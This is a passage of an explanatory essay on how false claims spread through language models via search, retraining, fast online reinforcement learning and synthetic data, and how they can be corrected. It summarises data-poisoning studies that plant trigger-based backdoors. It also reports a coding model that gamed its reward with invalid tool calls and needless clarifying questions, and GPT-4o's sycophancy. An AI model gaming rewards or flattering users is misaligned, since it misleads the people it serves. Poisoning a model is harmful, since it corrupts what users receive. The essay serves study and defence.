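A model usually learns little from a page that appears only once in its training data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues added invented facts to the training text of partly trained models. Each exposure made the models more likely to produce the facts, but the effect faded as training continued on other text. The gains can accumulate if the next exposure comes soon enough.

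Most research on repetition in training data has measured memorised wording. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models produce a passage about 1,000 times as often, on average, when it occurs ten times in the training data as when it occurs once.

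Duplicate removal should therefore weaken an error that spreads by copying, but it gives less protection against edited copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, showed that a near-copy can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. This effect depended mostly on shared wording and much less on shared meaning. Standard duplicate removal leaves many near-copies in place.

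An invented name may enter model weights more easily than a false claim with no fixed wording, such as a wrong explanation of why servers slow down, because the name is always spelled the same way. Duplicate removal will keep ten tutorials that explain Ferrywire's waiting time differently, but all ten have to spell `retry_ceiling` identically, so the model is trained on that string next to "Ferrywire" ten times.

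A model can also memorise a passage without giving its claim as an answer. It might complete the tutorial's sentence about `retry_ceiling` when given the first half, yet recommend a real option when a user asks how to limit the waiting time. The relevant measure for the training route is therefore the rise in false answers to ordinary questions, labelled *b* in the first section.

### The 250-document experiment

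In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many bad documents it takes to plant a particular behaviour in a model. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They wanted the models to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

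Each bad document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and repeated each combination three times, which gave 72 models. They compared what the models wrote with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 bad documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, about one in 620,000. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

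The trigger in this result had no other meaning in the training data, so no clean document taught the model to respond to it differently. A false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with all the pages that contradict it, so the result doesn't show that 250 web pages can make a model believe a false fact. An invented option falls between these two cases, because only the false pages contain the name `retry_ceiling`, but the manual and the forum threads also answer the question about Ferrywire's waiting time.

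The planted behaviour was also much simpler than a fact. Any hard-to-predict text after the trigger, such as random words, counted as success, whereas a model that has learned a false fact has to give specific content in reply to questions worded in many ways. Souly and colleagues got similar results for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger, but they describe the behaviours they tested as narrow and leave open whether more complex ones need more documents.

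Ordinary errors would also have to get through steps that the experiment left out. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a developer's filters might well remove pages that end in several hundred random tokens. A well-written tutorial would be harder to filter out. The researchers also didn't test whether the behaviour lasts through realistic fine-tuning. In the German experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

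In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. This is better evidence about false facts, but the articles repeated many claims on one theme, so the study doesn't show how many articles a single claim would need either.

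For some questions, far fewer than 250 pages might be enough. If only six pages mention a library and five of them recommend an option that doesn't exist, a model that learns anything about the library will probably learn the error. For other questions, thousands of false pages may have little effect because millions of pages are correct.

### Weights that change within hours

So far, errors have appeared to take months longer to spread through retraining than through search. Cursor's models are an exception because the company trains them on its users' actions and deploys the new weights the same day.

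Cursor Tab suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer can press Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company uses these choices in reinforcement learning. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Deploying new weights and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

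In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its average reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing any suggestion that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Suppose Tab suggests an invented option, `retry_ceiling`, and 60% of programmers accept it because the name looks right. The average reward is 0.35, so training makes the suggestion more likely compared with showing nothing, even if nobody checks whether the option exists. A real option accepted just as often would get the same reward, but an invented one may look simpler and be accepted more often.

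Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code in longer sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it if it passes. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

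Five hours is one twenty-fourth of the five days estimated for the retrieval route. If Composer recommends `retry_ceiling` in the morning and the user keeps the code, an updated model could be in use that afternoon. One accepted edit among billions of tokens would hardly change the model, though. Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say progress requires large batches of data. An error would have to occur in many conversations before this training noticeably strengthened it.

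Reinforcement learning also works on answers that the model already gives. A model that never produces `retry_ceiling` can't be rewarded for it, so this training wouldn't normally pick up an error from a web page. But if Composer finds the tutorial through search, follows it and is rewarded, the update may make the option more likely in later sessions, perhaps including some without the tutorial in the context. The error would then have passed from the index into the weights without waiting for pretraining.

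User feedback can remove errors just as quickly when users notice them. If an option crashes the program, users will complain or delete the code, and the next update will make the model less likely to suggest that option. But the code with `retry_ceiling` appears to work, so users have no reason to object.

Cursor has reported two problems caused by flaws in its scoring. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Training then favoured invalid requests on tasks where Composer was likely to fail, because they avoided a bad score. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the scoring after finding these problems. Both cases show that rapid training can spread bad behaviour to every user of a model, which is different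 from spreading one false name.

The fast updates don't refresh the rest of a model's knowledge. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released publicly. An error that Kimi learned in pretraining could therefore have passed to Composer through the weights, even if Cursor never collected the page that contained the error.

Cursor's accounts cover coding models inside its own product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other companies released a new model only every few months. OpenAI offers developers a snapshot of GPT-6 Astra so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. That would be hard if the model's weights changed every five hours. Developers of general-purpose chatbots could still use recent conversations to train their next version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

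### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

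OpenAI released the new weights to ChatGPT users and withdrew them in less than a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Unlike an error about one subject, a change in how readily a model agrees with users can affect almost any conversation. It could also make factual errors worse, because the model would be more likely to tell a user who already believes in `retry_ceiling` that it is a good choice.

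OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update had done well in automated tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

We can tell from the dates how quickly OpenAI can replace a model once a new version is ready, but not how long a user's thumbs-up took to affect that version, because OpenAI didn't say when it collected the ratings or how long the training took. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new fine-tuning, so a rating given just after one update would have come, on average, about ten weeks before the next.

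OpenAI could reverse the change in a day because it still had the earlier weights. A factual error that had been in every version since pretraining might not be so easy to fix.

### Training on a model's own answers

An error can enter the weights without being published. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it fine-tunes models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Anthropic lists data generated by other models among the training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5, along with feedback and other data that users have agreed to share.

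An answer collected in this way skips the crawler, the search index and the ranking. Suppose a developer asks an older version for 2,000 sample answers about Ferrywire's settings, and 3 in 100 recommend `retry_ceiling`. That puts 60 false examples into the fine-tuning data, all written as replies to the kind of question that users ask. A tutorial on the web would probably contribute far fewer, if it got through the filters at all. (Training several generations of models on each other's output can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy, but one generation is enough to pass on this error.)

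The developer could catch the error before training by comparing each option with the list in the manual, if it has the right manual and thinks to do so. Running the sample code wouldn't reveal the error, because Ferrywire ignores the invented option. Having another model check the answers might not help either if that model shares the older version's weights, because it may accept the same invented name.

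Adding more correct examples may be a weaker defence than it seems. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples and hardly on their share of the data. However, nothing else in that data contradicted the trigger. In the Ferrywire data, the other 1,940 answers would presumably recommend real options for the same questions, so they should count for more than the clean examples did in that experiment.

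How soon users see the error depends on when the developer releases the next fine-tuned version. The older model could write the false answers on the last day before training starts. If fine-tuning and testing then took three weeks, the new version could give users a false answer 21 days after the old one wrote it, even though the answer had never been crawled or indexed by a search engine.

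## Whether errors multiply on each pass, and how fast

An error multiplies only if each page containing it leads, on average, to more than one new page containing it, whether the error takes five days or 21 to reach another answer. Nobody seems to have measured that average for a real error on the open web. In experiments where search returned models' own text to them, the answers became much more alike, but accuracy hardly changed where researchers compared the answers with known facts.

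### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, *R*, is the average number of new erroneous pages that one erroneous page causes in one cycle. It is the product of three quantities:

*R* = *u* × *c* × *g*

Here *u* is the number of answers that use the page during the cycle, and *c* is the chance that such an answer repeats the error. *g* is the chance that somebody publishes a false answer as a page, a search engine indexes that page, and another instance retrieves it.

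With the invented figures from earlier, people ask about Ferrywire's waiting time 14 times a week, and the tutorial comes up in 80% of those conversations. If 70% of the answers in those conversations recommend `retry_ceiling`, the tutorial causes about 7.8 false answers a week. If one false answer in a hundred becomes a page that another instance retrieves, *R* is 0.08 for a weekly cycle. *R* would reach 1 only if about one in eight did. *g* is probably the smallest of the three factors, because most answers stay private, and it is also the one we know least about.

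If the cycle time is τ, one erroneous page leads after time *t* to a generation of

*R*^(*t*/τ)

erroneous pages on average. When *R* is above 1, the size of a generation doubles every

τ × ln 2 / ln *R*

For illustration, this section assumes a one-week cycle, with five days for another instance to retrieve the page, as estimated earlier for the tutorial, and two for somebody to publish the answer. At *R* = 1.2, errors would double about every 27 days (7 × 0.693 / 0.182) and multiply about 13,000-fold over the 52 cycles in a year (1.2^52).

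With *R* = 0.8, the first page leads to an average of 0.8 new pages, those lead to 0.64, and so on until the chain dies out. The average total, including the first page, is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 pages.

| Cycle time | *R* | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.8 | Never doubles | None (five pages in all) |
| 1 week | 1.05 | 99 days | 13-fold |
| 1 week | 1.2 | 27 days | 13,000-fold |
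| 30 days | 1.2 | 114 days | 9-fold |
| 1 year | 100 | 55 days on average | 100-fold, in one jump |

Cycle time affects how fast an error spreads, but whether the chain grows depends only on *R*. If a search engine halves its delays while *R* stays at 0.8, the error still reaches only five pages, though it gets there sooner.

The last row could describe a training route on which each false page leads to a hundred more through the next yearly model. A retrieval loop with weekly cycles matches that growth if *R* is about 1.09, because 1.09^52 is close to 100. Weekly cycles can therefore make up for a much weaker effect per cycle, provided *R* stays that high all year.

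### Why growth may not last

The formula assumes that each page has its whole effect within one cycle, but a real page can stay in the index much longer. If the tutorial causes 0.08 new pages a week and stays up for a year, it causes about four in total. That total suggests that the error is growing, although the weekly figure alone would suggest that it is dying out. The total is the better guide as long as the new pages find as many readers as the tutorial did.

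Errors probably won't multiply on each pass, because the pages that contain them all compete for the same 14 questions a week. Even if one of these pages came up for every question, the result would be 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 false answers a week, which would lead to about 0.1 new pages a week, compared with 0.08 from the tutorial alone. The error therefore spreads to four or five new pages a year, however many pages already contain it. On a subject with few competing pages, the first false page is already the source for most answers, so later ones can add little.

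Growth is exponential only if the new pages turn up for questions that the old ones didn't. That could happen if the option was copied into a guide to a different library, if somebody translated the tutorial, or if another company indexed a new page but not the original.

Luck matters too while a chain is short. Suppose each page produces new ones independently at random, with an average of 1.2 (a Poisson distribution). The probability *x* that a chain starting from one page eventually dies out then satisfies

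*x* = e^(1.2(*x* − 1))

which gives *x* ≈ 0.69. More than two thirds of such chains end by themselves, although the average keeps growing. The proportion would be higher still if a few pages did most of the spreading, as the original files did for react-codeshift.

### Models that retrieve their own pages

Experiments with repeated passes give some evidence about *c*, the chance of repetition. In August 2026, Druck and Smith reported 1,528 simulations in which a model retrieved pages it had written itself. In each round, the model answered a question ten times from a set of references. The software then had the model expand one or more of the answers into articles and added them to the references for the next round.

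In 1,165 of the simulations, or about 76%, the questions asked for comparisons of named things, such as restaurants or products. Druck and Smith counted the answers to these questions as collapsed when all ten named the same things. The other simulations used open-ended questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, and their answers counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair to be paraphrases.

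By these measures, 1,216 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table shows the results under the three designs for GPT-5.2 Chat, the version ChatGPT used at the time.

| Design | What changes in each round | Rounds | Comparisons collapsed, start → end | Open-ended collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-authored pages replace every reference | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
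| Replace One | One self-authored page replaces one reference | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One self-authored page joins a pool, and a search picks ten passages from it | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed in most of their simulations. In a control without self-authored pages, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would explain.

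A single self-authored page had a large effect. After it replaced one reference, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when self-authored pages replaced every reference. The models cited a self-authored page 39% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9% and human-written pages 7%.

This is partly because the self-authored pages answered the question more directly. But when Druck and Smith compared only pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models still cited their own 38% of the time and the others 13%. A model may favour its own style, or the page may agree with what the model would have answered anyway. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would make the Ferrywire tutorial more persuasive to copies of the model that wrote it.

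These results don't give a value for *R* or for the cycle time. A round lasts as long as the software takes to run it, so 20 rounds could correspond to weeks or decades on the web. The simulations also assume that somebody publishes an article in every round and that nobody else publishes anything in the meantime. Two of the designs assume that the model retrieves the article.

Druck and Smith also left out factual questions with one correct answer, because answers to those are already alike. Their collapse rate therefore measures loss of variety, not how often a false claim takes over. They work at Graphite, a marketing firm that has a tool for tracking prompts and could benefit if companies worry about their place in AI answers. But they also describe several settings they chose not to use that made collapse faster.

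### More alike without being more wrong

Answers can lose all their variety while the average error rate stays the same. Suppose `retry_ceiling` appears in 3% of answers, and each round's ten articles copy randomly chosen answers from the round before. The first ten articles have a 74% chance of all omitting the option, in which case it disappears at once. Otherwise, its share rises and falls at random until every answer contains it or none does.

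Random copying doesn't change the expected share, so an error that starts in 3% of answers has a 3% chance of ending up in all of them. Across 1,000 questions with an error like this, about 30 would end up with the error in every answer, and the other 970 or so would lose it. The average error rate would still be 3%, but a user who asks one of those 30 questions could no longer expose the error by asking again.

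Actual copying isn't purely random. Druck and Smith found that answers generally mentioned an item more often than the references did. An error would become more common on average if models copied it more readily than the correct alternative, and less common if they often checked it.

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether errors grow, because its loop used factual questions. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four collections and used five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over ten rounds, they added the models' answers to the searchable texts and asked the questions again.

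Accuracy stayed roughly level, so errors didn't spread to more questions overall. Many questions switched between right and wrong answers at first, but later fewer than 1% did so per round. By the tenth round, the top five texts for a question tended to be either all correct or all incorrect. Random copying would produce much the same pattern. Wrong answers also became less likely to be corrected, because search had stopped bringing up texts that contradicted them.

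Human-written texts also fell below 10% of the top 50 results. Five models each adding one text per question in every round would have produced about fifty texts per question by the end, enough to fill the top 50. That rate was a design choice, and the models are now several generations old.

In Liu's experiment, with models from 2026, false claims appeared more often when articles were returned to their writers. The complete claim appeared in 92 of 96 final articles with recirculation and 85 of 96 without. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 2.1 to 13.5 percentage points. The fall in endorsement is less certain, because its interval runs from a fall of 22.9 points to a rise of 6.3.

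We can't calculate *R* from these counts because Liu added new copies of the false claim in every round, so the chain could never die out. In another test, Liu removed the false detail from earlier articles where possible but left the outside copies in place. Over two runs, 71 of 96 new articles included the claim without rejecting it when the detail stayed in, compared with 72 of 96 after it was removed. Removing a claim from recycled text may do little when other sources keep supplying it.

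### How often model-written pages reach the results

The last factor, *g*, depends partly on how model-written pages rank. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten pages from Google and added up to twenty that GPT-5-nano had written by combining the Google pages.

At the end, synthetic pages made up 67% of the available pages but filled about 80% of the top ten places. This held for BM25, a standard method that scores matching words, and for a ranker based on a language model. About 40% of the synthetic pages reached the top ten, compared with about 20% of the originals. GPT-5-nano's instructions were to include distinctive keywords from the Google pages, so ordinary model-written text may have a smaller advantage.

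The accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the model-based ranker. The synthetic pages were correct more often than the originals (67% against 52%, as judged by a model), presumably because each was based on several sources. A page about `retry_ceiling` would have only the tutorial as a source.

Yu and colleagues also tested pages in which a model was used to replace facts with plausible falsehoods. The model-based ranker kept these pages to less than 0.1% of the top ten places. BM25 gave them 24% when they made up half of the pages and 19% when they made up two thirds.

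The model-based ranker excluded nearly all of the deliberately altered pages, including nearly all of the 38% that the judging model rated as correct, but this doesn't show that the ranker recognises falsehoods. A model wrote these pages without access to the Google results, so they may have ranked low for other reasons. An honest tutorial with one invented option is probably more like the synthetic pages that ranked well. Yu and colleagues never fed the final answers back into the search, so their experiment covers only one pass.

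Other experiments compare human-written and model-written versions of the same text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 retrievers, which are programs that select passages by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Five had been trained mainly on passages that people had marked as relevant to a query, and these ranked the model-written version higher in nearly every collection. The other eight gave mixed results.

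Training seems to cause the preference. When the researchers trained three of the other retrievers on such examples, all three shifted towards model-written text. Passages marked as relevant tend to have more predictable wording than other passages, as does model-written text, so a retriever can learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) showed that retrieval methods that match words behave differently. With queries written by people, BM25 favoured human-written text in all eight main collections. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, that preference shrank in every collection and reversed slightly in three. Queries written by a model tend to use the same kinds of words as pages written by a model. This matters for how errors spread through retrieval because model instances usually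 write their own search queries.

A ranking advantage can decide whether an error grows if *R* is already near 1. Doubling the chance of retrieval might raise *R* from 0.6, where a chain averages 2.5 pages, to 1.2, which is above 1, where the error can keep growing. The advantage makes no difference for a question that only one page answers.

Model-written text is common enough for such preferences to matter. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from more than five million pages that nearly 25% contained AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was highest among pages at the edges of the web's link network. These pages start at a disadvantage on crowded subjects.

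Even so, Druck and Smith classed 38.9% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. We can't attribute the difference between 25% and 42.7% to ranking, because the two studies used different detection methods. Druck and Smith's questions were also mostly product-style comparisons, for which marketers write many pages. These shares also don't show how many of the pages contain errors, or which model wrote them.

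### Training on model-written text

Training can also form a loop, when a developer trains each version of a model on text from the previous one. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can lead to model collapse. In Druck and Smith's summary, the model's probabilities concentrate on fewer and fewer possibilities until its text no longer resembles the original data.

Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then make a new die whose probabilities match the results, the new die can never roll a 2, and neither can any die made from its rolls. The chance of missing at least one face in ten rolls of a fair die is about 73%. In the same way, a model trained only on a sample of another model's text can lose whatever the sample left out.

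The main reply is that developers don't have to throw the original data away. A simple calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a model has to learn only one average, from *n* examples whose variance is σ². The first version's estimate has an error with variance σ²/*n*. If each later version trains only on *n* examples from the one before, every generation adds the same amount again, and after *T* generations the variance is

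*T* × σ²/*n*

If the developer keeps all the earlier data, the batch added in generation *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total and moves the average by only that fraction. The variance is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*T*²) × σ²/*n*

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacing the data multiplies the variance by 10, while keeping it multiplies the variance by only 1.55.

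Later work on larger problems broadly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that keeping real data in every generation can reduce it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that fully replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse in a simplified statistical setting, and argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

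*Context Collapse* (2026) describes a less reassuring result: as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. The findings are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) covers another remedy, checking synthetic data before using it.

Public training sets usually resemble the case in which the old data stays. FineWeb, for example, includes many Common Crawl snapshots from before chatbots became popular. But keeping old data is better at preserving variety than at preventing errors, because no old page contradicts a newly invented option such as `retry_ceiling`. A developer who keeps all the data also keeps the tutorial after the company has deleted it.

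### Why *R* behaves differently in training

In the first section's example, a version that had learned the option weakly gave 2 false answers a day, or 730 a year. If one in a hundred of those answers became a page, that version would produce about seven new erroneous pages a year. With yearly training, errors would grow about as fast as in a weekly retrieval loop with an *R* of about 1.04.

This assumes that each of those pages affects the next version as much as the tutorial affected the last one. A single page usually has almost no effect, but repetition can have a disproportionately large effect, as it does for memorised wording. On the training route, *R* may therefore be close to zero while only one page contains the error, and rise well above 1 once many do.

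When errors spread through search, the first page about an obscure option can have most of the effect, and each further page adds less. Those further pages may matter more for training. Four or five new pages a year would hardly change search-based answers about Ferrywire, but they would give the next model version several training examples of `retry_ceiling` instead of one.

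## How long errors last after correction

If the company learns that `retry_ceiling` doesn't exist, it can usually have the tutorial hidden from Google's results within a day, or wait a few days to a few weeks for Google to pick up a corrected version. Neither changes the weights of a model that has already learned the option. Several recent Claude and GPT versions stayed in service for 12 to 25 months, and a newer version can learn the same error.

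### Correcting the original page

If the company replaces the false sentence with a correct one, Google's index keeps the old text until Googlebot next visits the page, which may not happen for a long time if the page has never changed before. The company can request a new visit, though Google accepts these requests only from people who manage the page.

Hiding the page is faster, since a request to block an address usually takes up to a day, according to Google's help page for site owners, *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*. Google doesn't guarantee that it will accept the request. The block lasts about six months, and Google can keep crawling the page, so the false sentence can reappear when the block ends if the company hasn't fixed the tutorial. The owner can also clear only the snippet, the extract shown in the results, until Google next indexes the page. That helps with instances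 that read snippets without opening pages, but the old text can still make the page come up in searches.

To make the removal permanent, the company has to delete or change the text, put the page behind a password, or add a noindex tag, which asks search engines to leave the page out. Some search engines ignore the tag. Google warns against using robots.txt for this, presumably because a crawler that can't visit the page can't detect the change. The company also has to cover every address that leads to the tutorial, including versions with different capitalization.

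All of this applies only to Google Search. According to Practical Ecommerce's *How to Remove a Web Page from Google*, blocks made with Bing's own tool last at most 90 days. If a company hid the tutorial on both engines without correcting it, the tutorial would return on Bing about three months before it returned on Google.

The delay in removing a page can matter more than the delay in finding it. If a page is online for *L* days, a search engine takes *D*(in) days to index it and *D*(out) days to drop it after deletion, the page is searchable for

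*L* − *D*(in) + *D*(out)

days. Say the tutorial is online for ten days and Google takes four days to index it, as in the earlier estimate. If Google then needs three weeks to notice the deletion, the tutorial is searchable for 10 − 4 + 21 = 27 days, most of them after the company took it down. With a removal request that works in one day, the total is 7 days. At the 7.8 false answers a week assumed earlier, the slow removal leads to about 30 false answers and the fast one to about 8.

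### Copies on other sites

The company can't use the Removals tool on somebody else's help page. Google's *Refresh Outdated Content tool* describes an alternative that anyone with a Google account can use, but only after the other site has deleted or changed its page. If the page is still up, the request must include a word or two that appeared in the search result but are no longer on the page. For a help page that has removed the invented option `retry_ceiling`, the option's name would be enough.

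| Situation | What the company can do | Time Google gives | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has corrected its own page | Request a new crawl | A few days to a few weeks | Old text stays searchable until then |
| It wants its own page hidden | Use the Removals tool | Up to a day | The block ends after about six months |
| Another site has fixed its copy | Use the Refresh Outdated Content tool | A few days | The request covers one address at a time |
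| Another site still has the error | Write to the owner | None | The owner may not answer |

Google tells people not to use the refresh tool on a live page just because they think the page is wrong. It has separate procedures for content such as personal information, but a mistaken software setting is unlikely to qualify for those. The correction in the last row of the table therefore depends on whether the page's owner is willing to make it.

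The company also has to know that the copies exist. It can find word-for-word copies by searching for the tutorial's sentences. A help page that an instance wrote from the tutorial may share only the option's name with it. That name is distinctive enough to search for, but an error without a fixed wording, such as a wrong explanation of how Ferrywire counts retries, would be much harder to trace.

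### Private repositories in Bing's cache

A chatbot can also return a page's contents after people can no longer open the page. *Wayback Copilot* (2025), by the AI security vendor Lasso, describes this happening with one of Lasso's own GitHub repositories, which had briefly been public by mistake. After Lasso made the repository private, its link led to a "not found" error, but Microsoft's Copilot could still return its contents, apparently from a copy stored by Bing. ChatGPT, which also used Bing's search results, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but gave no data from it.

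To find other cases, Lasso then listed organisations' repositories that had been public at some point in 2024, checked which ones now gave a "not found" error, and searched Bing for stored pages from those. It extracted data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. GitHub shows the same error for deleted and private repositories, so each of these could have been either.

Microsoft rated the problem as low severity but removed the links to cached pages from Bing's results and closed the web address that served them. Lasso's research post says this took two weeks. The dates in Lasso's press release suggest it took longer, since Lasso reported the problem in November 2024 and Microsoft made the change in January 2025. On January 14, after the change, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that had been removed from GitHub over a legal dispute, and Copilot still returned the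 contents of one of the repository's files.

Lasso had an interest in presenting the problem as serious. It also doesn't report when each repository disappeared, so we can't work out from its numbers how long Bing kept a typical copy. Microsoft may have changed Copilot since. But the January test shows that someone who checks a correction by hand can be misled. The company might get an error at the tutorial's address, find no cached link in Bing, and conclude that the false text was gone while a chatbot could still read it, so asking the chatbot is a better check.

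### Remedies for an error in the weights

The developer of a version that learned `retry_ceiling` in training can work around the error or replace the weights, and each method has gaps.

The easiest remedy is to let the model search and find the corrected page. DeepSeek-R1-8B reversed its answers in 67.6% of cases when separate documents contradicted them, which helps if the documents are true. However, the remedy only works when a search takes place. If half of the conversations about Ferrywire's waiting time include a search that brings up the correction, and the correction works 67.6% of the time, then 1 − 0.5 × 0.676, or about 66%, of the false answers remain. A newer or larger model may respond better to corrections than this small one did, but it might not search if it gives the false answer with high probability, which is when the correction would be most useful.

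A developer can also correct an error without training by adding a line, such as "Ferrywire has no `retry_ceiling` option", to the instructions that every instance receives at the start of a conversation. This takes effect quickly, but the developer has to know about the error first. It is practical only for a handful of serious errors, because nobody could list every wrong software setting this way. OpenAI relied on changed instructions for only about a day before it began to withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

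Fine-tuning on correct answers changes the model's weights, but it is uncertain how much correct material is needed. In Souly and colleagues' German experiment, clean text weakened the planted behaviour only slowly, but that text was unrelated to the trigger. A few hundred examples in which someone asks about Ferrywire's waiting time and gets the right setting ought to work better, because they train the model to give a different answer to the same question. The developer then has to test and release the result, which takes hours at Cursor and usually weeks or months elsewhere.

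Model editing is more selective than training on many examples. It calculates a small change to some of the weights that makes the model give a chosen answer to a chosen question. A good edit should also work when users phrase the question differently, carry over to related tasks (the model should also stop putting `retry_ceiling` into sample code), and not change answers about other libraries. A test that only repeats the edited question will therefore overstate the edit's reliability.

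Fine-tuning and editing both produce a new version of the model. A program that requests an older dated snapshot keeps using the old weights, with the error, until its owner switches it to another version or the developer shuts the snapshot down.

### How long old versions stay in service

Developers shut old versions down, usually for reasons unrelated to errors. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that on September 30, 2026, the company announced that it would remove Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its developer service on November 30. Earlier entries from Anthropic and its notice for Claude 3 Opus give the shutdown dates for four older models. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum relaying an email from the company, gives the shutdown date for a version of GPT-4o made for search.

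The table counts from the date in each version's name, which is normally close to its release, and rounds to the nearest month.

| Version | Date in its name | Shutdown date | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 22, 2024 | February 19, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 |
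| GPT-4o search preview | March 11, 2025 | July 23, 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 |

The median is 16 months. The sample has only six versions and leaves out those still running, some of which will last longer. Anthropic has said it won't retire one of its current models before October 7, 2027. A version can also lose most of its users well before it is shut down, when a chatbot switches to a newer model by default, so the months in the table don't all represent the same number of false answers.

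A model version can repeat an error that was corrected before its release. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data ends in July 2025. If the company had corrected the tutorial on August 1, 2025, the model could have learned the old text and kept repeating it until the end of November 2026, 16 months after the correction. Moving to a newer version doesn't always help, because several releases in a row can share a cutoff, as the recent Gemini Flash models do.

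Published model weights have no shutdown date. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K2.5 or built another model on it can run it for as long as they like.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-documented error to survive from one generation of models to the next is "vegetative electron microscopy," a meaningless scientific term that has appeared in about two dozen papers. The similarly named scanning electron microscopy is a common way to photograph very small structures.

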